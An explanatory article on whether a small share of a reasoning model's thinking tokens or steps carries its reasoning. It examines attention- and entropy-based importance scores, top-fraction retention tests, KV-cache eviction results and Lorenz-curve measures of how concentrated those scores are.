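# Whether a few tokens or steps carry most of a language model's reasoning, and what top-fraction retention tests show

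## What does it mean to say that a few tokens carry a model's reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before answering. The working can run to thousands of words on a single mathematics problem, and much of it looks dispensable to a human reader, such as restated questions, repeated checks of the same sum, and false starts. Several research groups have proposed that most of it is dispensable, and that a small share of the text, perhaps a fifth or a third, determines whether the answer is right. Some of them call this an 80/20 rule or a Pareto principle. These labels cover at least four different claims, which need different experiments, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

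### Tokens, traces and steps

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of one. To write each token, the model first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (the *next-token probabilities*). The software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text the model reads before the next draw. The model writes its reasoning this way too, one token at a time.

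The *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer, and its tokens are *thinking tokens*. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 put tags around the trace, so researchers can separate it from the answer automatically. Traces are long. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter model's responses to hard competition problems averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. One example in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) exceeds 12,000 tokens.

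A single token such as "the" or "+" means little alone, so many researchers work with *steps* instead, which are usually sentences. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) cuts traces at the ends of sentences and paragraphs. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits them at blank lines, which tends to give longer steps. The choice of unit changes what a percentage means, because a fifth of the steps is readable prose with gaps, while a fifth of the tokens, picked one by one across the trace, is mostly unreadable to a person.

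### Where importance scores come from

An *importance score* is a number meant to measure how much a token or step matters to the answer. Many scores are based on quantities that a model already computes as it runs.

One of these is *token entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token at a given position. If $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of the $j$-th token in the vocabulary at position $t$, the entropy there is

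$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \ln p_{t,j}.$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With only two candidates in play:

- probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 give $H \approx 0.001 + 0.007 = 0.008$;
- probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 give $H \approx 0.347 + 0.347 = 0.693$.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, wrote on problems from the American high-school competition AIME. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was about as sure of them as in the first line above. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, close to the coin flip in the second line. The uncertain tokens tended to be words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", which open a new stretch of reasoning. The near-certain ones were word endings, bits of code and pieces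 of formulas.

Entropy is measured at each position, so the same word can have high entropy in one place and low entropy in another. A word's usefulness also varies by position. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) follow the word "Wait" through a single trace. Near the beginning, it led to a check that exposed a misreading of the problem. More than a thousand tokens later, it reopened a step the model had already confirmed and added about 700 tokens.

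The other common ingredient is the *attention weight*, the share of a model's reading, at one position, that goes to an earlier token. For each token the model computes three vectors: a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$. To work out what follows position $t$, it compares the query at $t$ with the key of every token $j$ up to that point and turns the matches into shares:

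$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_i / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The shares add up to one, and the model takes in the value vectors in those proportions. It does this many times in parallel, in many layers, so anyone who wants a single number per token has to add up or average a large pile of weights. Bogdan and colleagues caution that a heavy weight doesn't establish a causal link. It shows that the model read a token, which is weaker than showing that the answer depended on it.

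The keys and values of a token don't change after the model computes them, so the software stores them in a *KV cache* and reuses them each time the model writes a new token. The cache grows with every token and becomes very large on long traces. Deleting a token's entry prevents the model from looking at that token when it writes later ones. The token's earlier influence remains, because the model already used it to compute the stored keys and values of the tokens written between it and the deletion.

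### The 80/20 rule

The rule comes from economics and factory management. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto studied how unequally people hold land and wealth by plotting the fraction of individuals whose holdings exceeded each level, as *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) recounts. In *The Non-Pareto Principle; Mea Culpa* (1974), the American quality engineer Juran recalls noticing in the 1920s that a few kinds of defect accounted for most of the faults in a product. He found the same pattern in absenteeism and car accidents, and in the late 1940s he named the general rule after Pareto. He came to regret the name because Pareto's models dealt only with wealth.

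The numbers 80 and 20 have no special standing. They describe one degree of skew among many. For quantities that follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$ above 2, Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives the share $W$ that belongs to the top fraction $P$:

$$W = P^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}.$$

Only one value of the exponent $\alpha$ makes the top 20% hold exactly 80%. Newman's estimated exponents imply that the richest fifth of Americans hold about 80% of the wealth, the top fifth of web sites get about two-thirds of the visits, and the largest tenth of US cities house about 60% of the population. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) presents the 80/20 rule as an illustration of heavy skew and warns against claiming more truth for statistical laws than the data support.

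Wealth also differs from reasoning in that its shares add up to 100%. If the richest fifth own 80% of the land, everyone else owns the remaining 20%. But if a model still reaches 80% of its usual accuracy from a fifth of its thinking tokens, we can't infer how much the other four-fifths contribute. They might be useless or contain a second complete route to the answer.

### Four claims under one slogan

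The most modest claim is that when every thinking token is given an importance score, a small share of the tokens holds most of the total. Anyone with the scores can check this without editing the trace or running the model again. How much this matters depends entirely on whether the score measures anything relevant.

A stronger claim is that a small subset of the trace is *sufficient*, meaning that the model still reaches the answer when the rest is removed. Retention tests address this claim directly. Guo and colleagues kept only the 30% of thinking tokens with the highest attention scores, found accuracy close to that of the full trace, and described this as a Pareto principle in reasoning models.

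The claim can also mean that a few steps change where the reasoning ends up. To test this, a researcher returns to a point in the trace and has the model continue from there many times, both with and without the step. Each continuation is a *rollout*. If the two sets of rollouts end in different answers, the step was a turning point. This test lets the rest of the trace vary, whereas a retention test starts from a finished text.

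The remaining claim is about learning. Developers train reasoning models partly through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the token choices in successful attempts more probable. Wang and colleagues report that training on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy matched or beat training on all of them. This finding is about which tokens are useful for training, and a finished model may still need the others to get any answer right.

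### Sufficient and necessary

A step is *necessary* if removing it stops the model from reaching the answer. Necessity differs from sufficiency, but people often confuse the two, usually by inferring from "these tokens were enough" that "the other tokens did nothing".

Yu and colleagues define both in terms of interventions, borrowing from the theory of causation. Their probability of sufficiency applies to a case where the model would have answered wrongly. Put a given chain of steps in place of the original reasoning, and ask how likely the answer is to become right. Their probability of necessity applies to a case where the model answered correctly. Corrupt one step, let the model write the later steps afresh, and ask how likely the answer is to become wrong. The two combine into

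$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(A_{S} = y,\; A_{S'} \neq y),$$

the probability that the original chain $S$ gives the correct answer $y$ while the altered chain $S'$ doesn't.

Their example is the sum 99² + 99 + 1. A trace that reaches 9,901 and then repeats the whole calculation is sufficient but contains unnecessary steps. A trace that stops at 99² = 9,801 contains a useful step but is not sufficient. Whether a step is useful also depends on the method, since calculating 9,801 is unnecessary if the model rewrites 99² + 99 as 99 × 100.

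In practice the tests are cruder. Nikankin and colleagues append a phrase such as "So the answer is" to a subset of the steps, sample five completions, and call the subset sufficient if at least four are correct. They acknowledge that the sentence that states the answer would pass by itself, because the model can copy it.

Deleting a sentence to test whether it is necessary can also give an ambiguous result. *Thought Branches* (2025) shows that models often regenerate a deleted idea later in their reasoning. If accuracy holds up after the deletion, the sentence may have been unimportant, or its content may have been so important that the model wrote it again.

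### The same trace, four verdicts

The ten-step trace below is invented, but it uses the same problem as a real trace that Bogdan and colleagues examined, and its reasoning follows roughly the same course. The question is how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has.

1. The number has five base-16 digits.
2. Each base-16 digit stands for four bits, so that makes 5 × 4 = 20.
3. Let me check by converting the number to decimal.
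4. 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 and 6 × 4,096 = 24,576.
5. 6 × 256 = 1,536, 6 × 16 = 96, and 6 × 1 = 6.
6. The total is 419,430.
7. That lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288.
8. So it has 19 bits, which disagrees with 20.
9. The first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and the zero in front doesn't count.
10. The answer is 19.

Step 10 or step 8 is sufficient on its own, because the model can copy the answer from it. With both removed, step 7 is still enough for any model that knows how many bits a number in that range has. Steps 2 and 9 are also enough, because together they give 20 bits less one for the leading zero. These two subsets share no steps, and either one gives 19. So 10% of the steps would suffice, as would a different 20%, and neither subset is necessary because the other also gives the answer. A researcher who tried only step 7 and wrote that the other nine steps contributed nothing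 would be wrong about steps 2 and 9.

A strong model might even answer this question correctly with no trace at all, in which case every subset is sufficient, including the empty one. To guard against this, Nikankin and colleagues keep only problems that the model fails at least four times out of five when it has to answer without reasoning.

Step 3 contains no arithmetic, so deleting it from the finished trace would leave all the sums in place. Yet it may be the reason the model doesn't answer 20. In the real trace, Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 rollouts from each sentence and found that expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, while the model was heading towards an answer of 20 bits. It jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. A test that made the model answer immediately didn't detect this, because at sentence 13 the model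 hadn't yet done the conversion.

Steps 4 to 6 are the reverse case. They contain the work needed to reach the answer, but nearly any continuation after step 3 will include them, so a rollout-based measure would score them low.

Attention could give a third ranking. When the model writes its final "19", it may well put most of its attention weight on steps 8 and 10, where that number already appears. The scores would then be very concentrated, but a researcher would learn from them mainly where the answer is written down, and little about how the model found it.

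The start of step 3 probably matters most for training. The model could easily have written "So the answer is 20" there, and learning to check first would help it on many other problems. There is less to learn from the products in step 4, at least for a model that can already multiply, but it still has to write them or find an alternative each time it uses this method.

### Why people care

The most immediate reason the question matters is money. According to Zeng and colleagues, switching on reasoning in the model Qwen-4B raised accuracy by 24.1% and used 4.5 times more tokens, and providers bill by the token. If much of that text is unnecessary, a model could stop earlier. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that about half of all reasoning tokens come after the model's predicted answer last changes, so perfect early stopping could save at most about half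 of them. The model could also write the full trace but store less of it. Guo and colleagues cut peak KV-cache memory by a factor of 3.3 to 5.7 by discarding the entries of low-scoring thinking tokens. Response times fell by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6, and accuracy stayed about the same.

For savings like these, an engineer only needs a sufficient subset of tokens, even if another subset would have worked equally well. It is harder to choose the tokens in time, because the software has to pick them while the model is still writing, before there is an answer to score them against.

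The idea that a few tokens carry a model's reasoning could also be useful in training. If most of the learning comes from a minority of tokens, developers can concentrate updates on those tokens and might get a better model from the same attempts.

Reading traces is more demanding. Safety researchers study them for signs of how a model reached its answer, but nobody can carefully read 4,000 tokens of every response. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that a small sufficient core of steps may be a better target for monitoring than the whole trace. That could work, but a core that is sufficient without being necessary might leave out the passage the model relied on. Readers also can't easily find the consequential steps by eye. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that these steps can be identified from the text reasonably well when the response is wrong, but hardly at all when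 it is right.

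## How does a top-fraction retention test work, and what did it find?

Guo and colleagues ran the retention test behind the claim that about 30% of a model's thinking tokens are enough. They presented the test in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as the basis for a method of saving memory.

The experiments used two small open models that DeepSeek built by *distillation*, which means training a small model on text written by a larger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. One started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Both date from January 2025 and are far weaker than today's leading models, so the percentages may not hold for those.

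Five of the six benchmarks are mathematical. AIME24 and AIME25 each contain the 30 problems from that year's AIME competition, and AMC23 comes from an easier contest in the same series. GK23EN has English versions of questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. MATH500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty. The sixth benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has graduate-level science questions.

### Scoring tokens by the attention they receive

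The model first generates five ordinary responses to each question, each up to 16,384 tokens long. Guo and colleagues discard any response that reaches this limit before the trace ends. They mention no correctness filter at this stage, so traces that lead to a wrong answer presumably stay in.

They then pass each finished text through the model once more, with question, trace and answer together. The model writes nothing on this pass. Its only purpose is to record the attention weights that run from the answer tokens back to the thinking tokens. A thinking token's importance score is the total attention it receives from all the answer tokens, added up over every layer of the model and every *attention head* (one of the parallel attention calculations within a layer):

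$$I_{t_j} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{a_i,\,t_j}$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the answer tokens, $t_j$ is the $j$-th thinking token, and $\ell$ and $h$ number the layers and heads.

The table below works through an invented example with a one-layer, one-head model, a five-token trace, and the two-token answer "19 bits".

| | "between" | "2¹⁸" | "so" | "19" | "bits" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
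| Attention from answer token "19" | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Attention from answer token "bits" | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Importance score | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The attention rows add up to less than one because the rest of the attention goes to the question and the answer. Keeping the top 40% of this trace would leave "19" and "bits", which together are the answer, so the model could copy it. Real traces usually contain their answers too.

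The answers in the experiment are longer than two tokens. Guo and colleagues describe reasoning models as summarizing their reasoning before arriving at a result, so the answer tokens include a written solution as well as the final number. Each answer token counts equally in the sum, so a thinking token can score highly because it helped with the written solution, even if the final number didn't depend on it.

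The score is also available only after the model has answered, and a token can score just as highly for contributing to a wrong answer as to a right one.

### Cutting the trace down

The researchers rank the thinking tokens by score and keep only the top $p$%, for $p$ = 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. For comparison, they also test keeping only the bottom $p$% or a random $p$%. They add the kept tokens to the full original question and have the model go straight to its final answer. They run every version five times and report the average accuracy.

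Guo and colleagues used a program that labels parts of speech to see what sort of words survive. They divided the tokens into ten equal groups by score and found that nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs make up a larger share of the high-scoring groups. They conclude that the low-scoring tokens are mostly grammatical scaffolding, which a reader can do without once the sentence is complete. This classification is crude for mathematics because it counts every other part of speech, including numerals, as scaffolding.

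Keeping the top-ranked tokens works much better than keeping random or bottom-ranked ones, and with about the top 30%, the model recovers nearly all of its usual accuracy. Guo and colleagues also plot the six benchmarks separately at 30%, and the score on each is nearly the same as with the full trace.

That is a striking result with 70% of the tokens missing, but the remaining 30% is still a lot of text. In a 12,000-token trace it is 3,600 tokens, which is longer than many complete traces. The test also used no keep fractions between 20% and 30%, so the results don't show where in that range accuracy levels off.

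Average accuracy can stay the same even if individual answers change, for example if the shortened traces fix ten problems and ruin ten others. The researchers also dropped responses that didn't finish within 16,384 tokens, which were probably for the hardest problems. The finding therefore applies only to problems the model can finish thinking about within that limit.

The model can also fill in some of the missing reasoning. It writes its new answer under the same settings as before, including the same generous length limit. If it writes out a short solution, as it usually does, it can redo a missing multiplication. The kept tokens might then only need to indicate the method and a few intermediate values. They would still be sufficient in the sense that the model reaches the answer from them, but the model would be working out part of the reasoning again.

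### Is it 20% or 30%?

Guo and colleagues use both the 20% and 30% figures, which come from different measurements. Only about 20% of the thinking tokens have scores that stand out (in one trace of more than 12,000 tokens, 21.1% scored above the mean). The 30% figure describes accuracy and comes from the retention test.

The paper's introduction conflates the share of tokens with significant scores with the share retained for near-full accuracy. It identifies the 20% of tokens with significant scores, then reports that the model kept close to its full accuracy when the researchers retained "these tokens". The section on the experiment puts the retained share at about 30%, and the conclusion gives 20% to 30%.

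The experimental figure of 30% is the better one to quote. The difference between the two figures matters in practice, since it amounts to 1,200 tokens in a 12,000-token trace. It also affects the comparison with the Pareto principle, which Guo and colleagues explain in a footnote as 20% of the factors driving 80% of the outcomes. Their test found a different degree of skew, with 30% of the tokens recovering nearly all of the accuracy.

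### Choosing tokens while the model is still writing

The importance score depends on the answer, so it can't be computed early enough to save any memory. Guo and colleagues therefore predict the score with a small neural network attached to the model's last layer. Each time the model processes a thinking token, this network takes the model's final internal vector for that token and estimates how much attention the token will receive from the answer.

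To train the predictor, they had the models solve problems from the training portion of MATH, a large collection of competition problems, and kept only the traces that led to correct answers: 7,142 for the Qwen model and 7,064 for the Llama model. They computed the true scores for the tokens in these traces and adjusted the predictor to reduce the squared error between its scores and the true ones, leaving the language model unchanged. For the Llama model, the 30% of tokens with the highest predicted scores included more than 80% of the tokens in the true top 20%. For the Qwen model, the top 40% were needed to include as many.

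The method, called DynTS, gives the KV cache a fixed budget and divides it into three parts. The first holds the question's entries permanently. The second holds the most recent tokens, whatever their scores, to keep the writing coherent. The third holds older thinking tokens, and when the cache fills up, DynTS deletes the ones with the lowest predicted scores.

On the harder benchmarks, the budget is 5,000 tokens, of which 2,000 are for recent text. If the question takes up 100, that leaves 2,900 places for older thinking tokens. With the Llama model's setting of 30%, the software keeps the best 870 of those and evicts 2,030. The model can then write another 2,030 tokens before the next eviction, when the software compares the 870 kept tokens with newer ones, so a token from early in a long trace remains only if it is selected every time.

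The 30% therefore applies to each round of eviction, not to the whole trace. If a response fits within the budget, the software evicts nothing. For longer responses, it keeps a smaller share as the trace grows.

The predictor has its own cost, so evicting too few tokens would make the model slower. If $d$ is the length of the model's internal vectors and $L$ the number of layers, the predictor needs $6d^2 + d$ arithmetic operations per token. After $n$ culls of $K$ tokens each, the shorter cache saves $4nLdK$ operations per token. The method comes out ahead when

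$$K > \frac{6d^2 + d}{4nLd} \approx \frac{1.5\,d}{nL}.$$

For the Llama model, with $d$ = 4,096 and $L$ = 32, this means at least 192 tokens at the first cull, and the actual number is well above that.

### How close is the trimmed cache to the full one?

Averaged over the six benchmarks, the Llama model scored 61.9% with the trimmed cache and 61.6% with the full one. The Qwen model scored 65.3% and 65.5%, respectively. The table gives the individual scores from Guo and colleagues, in per cent, with their 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

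| Benchmark | Llama, full cache | Llama, trimmed | Qwen, full cache | Qwen, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 47.3 (37.9–56.7) | 49.3 (41.4–57.2) | 52.0 (41.7–62.3) | 52.0 (47.3–56.7) |
| AIME25 | 28.6 (23.9–33.3) | 29.3 (25.9–32.7) | 35.3 (31.6–39.0) | 36.6 (31.6–41.6) |
| AMC23 | 86.5 (83.0–90.0) | 87.0 (84.5–89.5) | 87.5 (83.2–91.8) | 88.5 (85.0–92.0) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.4 (41.7–51.1) | 46.3 (42.8–49.8) | 49.0 (46.6–51.4) | 48.1 (45.2–51.0) |
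| GK23EN | 73.1 (70.9–75.3) | 72.3 (70.0–74.6) | 77.9 (76.5–79.3) | 76.4 (75.4–77.4) |
| MATH500 | 87.5 (86.0–89.0) | 87.2 (86.1–88.1) | 91.3 (90.4–92.2) | 90.0 (89.2–90.8) |

The near-perfect match in the averages is partly luck. With both models, the trimmed cache did as well or better on the three American competitions and slightly worse on the other three benchmarks. The competitions have few problems, so their scores are noisy. The Llama model's two-point gain on AIME24, which Guo and colleagues cite as a case of beating the full cache, is three more correct answers in 150 attempts. On MATH500, where each score is based on 2,500 attempts, the Qwen model lost 1.3 points. Since the average weights every benchmark equally, noisy gains on the small ones offset steadier losses on the large ones. For the Qwen model, a real loss of about a point fits the results at least as well as no loss.

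The confidence intervals support the same reading. The Qwen model's full-cache interval on AIME24 is more than 20 points wide, so the identical scores of 52.0% are weak evidence that trimming doesn't reduce accuracy there. On MATH500, its full-cache and trimmed-cache intervals are each less than two points wide and barely overlap. The intervals also seem to reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same problems. The Llama model's full-cache interval on AIME25 spans less than ten points, and 30 problems are too few to estimate accuracy on new problems of the same kind that precisely.

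A one-point drop is small for a cache several times smaller, and DynTS compares well with other methods. At the same budget, the best competing method reached 59.6% on the Llama model and 63.2% on the Qwen model. The predictor also worked outside mathematics without further training. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the trimmed cache lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.8 points and the Llama model's by 1.2.

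The potential gain from choosing tokens well depends on the model. When Guo and colleagues kept only the most recent tokens, the Llama model's average fell from 61.6% to 39.2%, but the Qwen model's fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%. Choosing older tokens well could therefore recover at most about six points for the Qwen model.

The fraction of tokens that must be kept also depends on the difficulty of the problem. On AIME24, cutting the budget from 5,000 tokens to 2,500 lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 49.3% to 40.0%. Guo and colleagues recommend larger budgets for complex problems, which suggests that no single fraction will work for every problem.

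### Deleting text and evicting cache entries

Evicting a token from the cache removes less than deleting it from the text, so the cache results support the retention test's findings less strongly than they seem to.

In the retention test, the model reads the shortened text from scratch. It computes keys and values for the kept tokens without any influence from the deleted ones. After an eviction, the model keeps using keys and values that the evicted tokens influenced.

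That influence builds up layer by layer. In a model's first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token itself and its position. Each layer's attention then mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the next layer computes its keys and values from the result. In the trace about the binary digits of 66666, the upper-layer entries for the total, 419,430, may therefore contain information about the products that went into it. If the software evicts the products and keeps the total, some of that information may remain in the cache.

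*KV-Repurpose* (2026), a study of reusing stored cache entries across requests, shows that the entries for a document can carry a name that appeared before it in the prompt. The researchers gave a model a prompt that began with a person's name and continued with an unrelated document. They saved only the document's cache entries, inserted them into a new prompt that didn't contain the name, and asked the model for the name. They tried 100 common surnames three times each, and the model produced the right one at least once for 35 of them. It never did when the entries came from a prompt without a name.

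The effect on reasoning can be large. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and to write a short summary after each one. Once the summary is complete, the software evicts the block and keeps the summary. They then compared two ways of running the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME24:

- In normal operation, the summary keeps the cache entries that the model computed while the full block was still in view. Accuracy was 66.1%.
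- In the alternative, the software discards those entries and has the model recompute them from the question and the summaries alone. Accuracy was 50.8%.

Each summary was generated by the same rule in both conditions, with the full block in view. The conditions differed in whether the summary's entries could carry anything from the block, and their results differed by 15.3 points.

The second arrangement resembles a retention test because the model has to work from the kept text alone. But the figure doesn't apply directly to Guo and colleagues' test. Kontonis and colleagues had trained their model with the richer entries, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar setup. The retention test also keeps scattered tokens from the original reasoning rather than model-written summaries of it.

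Kontonis and colleagues also directly measured how much information from an evicted block survives. They inserted a random five-digit code into one block of a trace and trained a small network to read the digits from the cache entries of later summaries. The network recovered 65% of the digits for an 8-billion-parameter model and 71% for a 32-billion-parameter one from the summary of that same block, even though the summary didn't mention the code. Guessing would get 10% right.

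The next summary is a stronger test, because the model began writing it only after the software had evicted the block. The network still recovered 27% and 23% of the digits from that summary, so information about them must have passed through the entries of the summary in between. The network did no better than chance on a summary that came before the code. The signal was almost absent in an early layer and clearest in the last one, as expected if each layer mixes in a little more of the earlier text.

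When a model does well with a trimmed cache, the evicted tokens may still be contributing through the entries that remain. The retention test avoids this problem because the model reads the shortened text from scratch. If it can answer from 30% of the text, then that text, together with whatever the model could work out for itself, was sufficient for that model.

### Losing tokens in the middle of a solution

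Eviction is also harsher than text deletion because it happens while the model is still reasoning. The retention test removes tokens after the trace is complete, when the model only has to answer. With a trimmed cache, the model has to continue the solution without the evicted entries. *KV-Rescue* (2026) points out that later steps can't use an evicted entry unless the system recomputes it or fetches it from elsewhere.

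This makes choosing tokens harder than a ranking of a finished trace would suggest. *LazyEviction* (2025) reports that attention to some tokens fades and later returns. For example, a model may go many steps without attending to the conditions given in the problem, then need them again. A method that evicts tokens that have received little recent attention can remove them before then. DynTS avoids this problem for the question by never evicting it. But it selects thinking tokens by predicting how much the *answer* will attend to them, and a token can be vital to the next reasoning step even if the answer never attends to it.

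A model can sometimes make up for lost tokens by redoing the work. *AbridgeKV* (2026) examines R-KV, an eviction method that scores tokens by both attention and redundancy. Compared with a full cache, the model wrote 40% more with a budget of 4,096 tokens and 69% more with a budget of 2,048. At the smaller budget, 56% of responses reached the length limit of about 32,000 tokens. *AbridgeKV* attributes the extra length to the model's tendency to recompute results that it has lost but still needs. When this happens, as when a model rewrites a deleted sentence, the final accuracy is weak evidence of whether the first copy was necessary.

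*SkipKV* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why responses grow longer, and adds that the tokens left in the cache can also cause problems. R-KV often keeps fragments of numbers and expressions from the model's working. In one case the final answer was the pair (6, 9), and the cache kept all of it except the 6. Such fragments may lead the model to recheck partial results.

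## Does an uneven spread of scores amount to an 80/20 rule?

Two findings seem to support the most modest form of the 80/20 claim, that a small share of the tokens accounts for most of the total importance score. Guo and colleagues found that 21.1% of the thinking tokens in their example trace scored above the mean, and they infer that the vast majority of reasoning steps only marginally influence the answer. In the sample from Wang and colleagues, half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01 and only 20% exceeded 0.672.

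Neither result gives the top fifth's share of the total, so neither establishes an 80/20 rule, even though a number close to 20% makes both sound like one. For the attention scores, that share could be almost anything.

The percentage of tokens that score above the mean doesn't determine how much of the total score they account for. Suppose 21.1% of the tokens score 1.1 and the rest score 1.0. The mean is 0.211 × 1.1 + 0.789 × 1.0 = 1.0211, so 21.1% of the tokens score above it. They account for 0.2321 / 1.0211 = 22.7% of the total, barely more than their share of the tokens. If the other tokens scored almost zero, the same 21.1% would account for nearly all of the total.

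The nearly equal case could plausibly occur in practice. If many of the model's attention heads spread a little attention across the whole trace, every token gets a similar base score, like the 1.0 in the example. Guo and colleagues describe the scores as highly sparse, so the real share is probably well above 23%, but that doesn't follow from the 21.1% figure.

### Measuring concentration with a Lorenz curve

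The right tool is the *Lorenz curve*, which the American economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905 to describe the concentration of wealth. To draw one for a trace, sort the $N$ tokens from the lowest score $s_{(1)}$ to the highest $s_{(N)}$, and calculate the share of the total that the lowest $k$ tokens hold:

$$L(k/N) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_{(j)}}.$$

The top fraction $p$ of tokens then holds $1 - L(1-p)$ of the total score. If all the scores are equal, the curve $L$ is a straight diagonal, and it falls further below the diagonal as the scores become more unequal. In an 80/20 split, the lowest 80% of tokens hold 20% of the total, so the curve passes through $(0.8, 0.2)$.

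The invented five-token trace that ended in "19 bits" had scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.19, 0.38 and 0.65, which add up to 1.30. Its Lorenz curve passes through cumulative shares of 2%, 6%, 21%, 50% and 100%. The top fifth is the single token "19", which accounts for half the total.

Each token raises the curve in proportion to its score, so the curve is steeper than the diagonal wherever tokens score above the mean. The gap between the two lines is therefore widest where scores cross the mean, which in Guo and colleagues' trace is 78.9% of the way along. The width of the gap at that point would measure how concentrated the scores are, but the 21.1% figure only shows where the gap is widest.

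Three standard distributions show how loosely the share above the mean is tied to the share that the top fifth holds.

- **Exponential.** If the mean is 1, a fraction $e^{-x}$ of the tokens score above $x$, so $e^{-1}$ = 36.8% are above the mean. The top fraction $p$ holds $p(1 - \ln p)$ of the total. For the top fifth, that is 0.2 × 2.609 = 52%.
- **Log-normal.** Here the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean score lies $\sigma/2$ standard deviations above the middle of that curve, so a share $\Phi(-\sigma/2)$ of the tokens exceed it, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 21.1% gives $\sigma$ = 1.606. Weighting every token by its score shifts the bell curve up by $\sigma$ standard deviations, and the top fifth begins 0.842 standard deviations above the middle. It therefore holds $\Phi(1.606 - 0.842)$ = 78%.
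- **Pareto.** Newman's formula for power laws gives an exact 80/20 split when $\alpha$ = 2.161. The mean is then $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha-2)$ = 7.21 times the lowest score, and the share of tokens above it is $7.21^{-(\alpha-1)}$ = 10.1%.

| Distribution of scores | Tokens above the mean | Share held by the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 21.1% score 1.1, the rest 1.0 | 21.1% | 21.5% |
| Exponential | 36.8% | 52% |
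| Log-normal, $\sigma$ = 1.606 | 21.1% | 78% |
| Pareto, exactly 80/20 | 10.1% | 80% |

Guo and colleagues don't report the shape of the score distribution, but if the scores in the example trace are roughly log-normal, they are close to an 80/20 split. A Pareto distribution with an 80/20 split would have only half as many tokens above the mean as a log-normal one.

Zeng and colleagues use the same kind of statistic, TokenProbe, which is the share of a response's tokens whose log-probability is above the response's mean. It seems useful as a gauge of efficiency, since accuracy was 31.4% higher and token use 57% lower in the quarter of responses with the highest TokenProbe than in the quarter with the lowest. They also present it as evidence that tokens differ in value, but it can't measure by how much. If 90% of the tokens have a log-probability of 0 and the rest have −2, TokenProbe is 90%.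 It is still 90% if the rest have −0.02, which is a probability of about 98%.

Bogdan and colleagues used *kurtosis*, which measures how extreme a distribution's outliers are, to find attention heads that focus on particular sentences. It suits that purpose, but it doesn't convert into a share of the total either. If the scores are all 1.1 or 1.0, subtracting 1 from each leaves the kurtosis unchanged but raises the high scorers' share of the total from 22.7% to 100%.

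### How concentrated is entropy?

Wang and colleagues set the entropy threshold at the 80th percentile, so a fifth of the tokens had to exceed it. The same would be true of any score without ties, even one drawn at random. The evidence of an uneven spread is the threshold's value, which is at least 67 times the entropy of the median token.

These figures also set a lower limit on the top fifth's share of total entropy. The share is lowest if every token in the top fifth has an entropy of 0.672 and the other tokens have the highest values consistent with the figures, which are 0.01 for 50.64% of all tokens and 0.672 for the remaining 29.36%. Averaged over all tokens, the top fifth then contributes 0.134 and the others 0.202, so the top fifth holds 40% of the total. The real share must be higher, and the figures are consistent with a share close to 100%.

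In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 45.9 million tokens by entropy and calculated how much each percentile added to the total. The tokens came from three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, working on seven datasets. The lowest 60% of tokens added almost nothing, so the top 40% held nearly all the entropy. The top fifth is the higher half of that group, so it must have held at least about half of the total. This is solid evidence that a minority of tokens holds most of the entropy in these models' output as a whole.

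### The same ranking can give any share

A retention test uses only the order of the scores, so how concentrated they are doesn't determine the accuracy after most tokens are removed. Squaring every score, or taking its square root, leaves the order unchanged, so the test would keep the same tokens and measure the same accuracy. But in the log-normal example, squaring raises the top fifth's share from 78% to 99%, and taking square roots lowers it to 48%.

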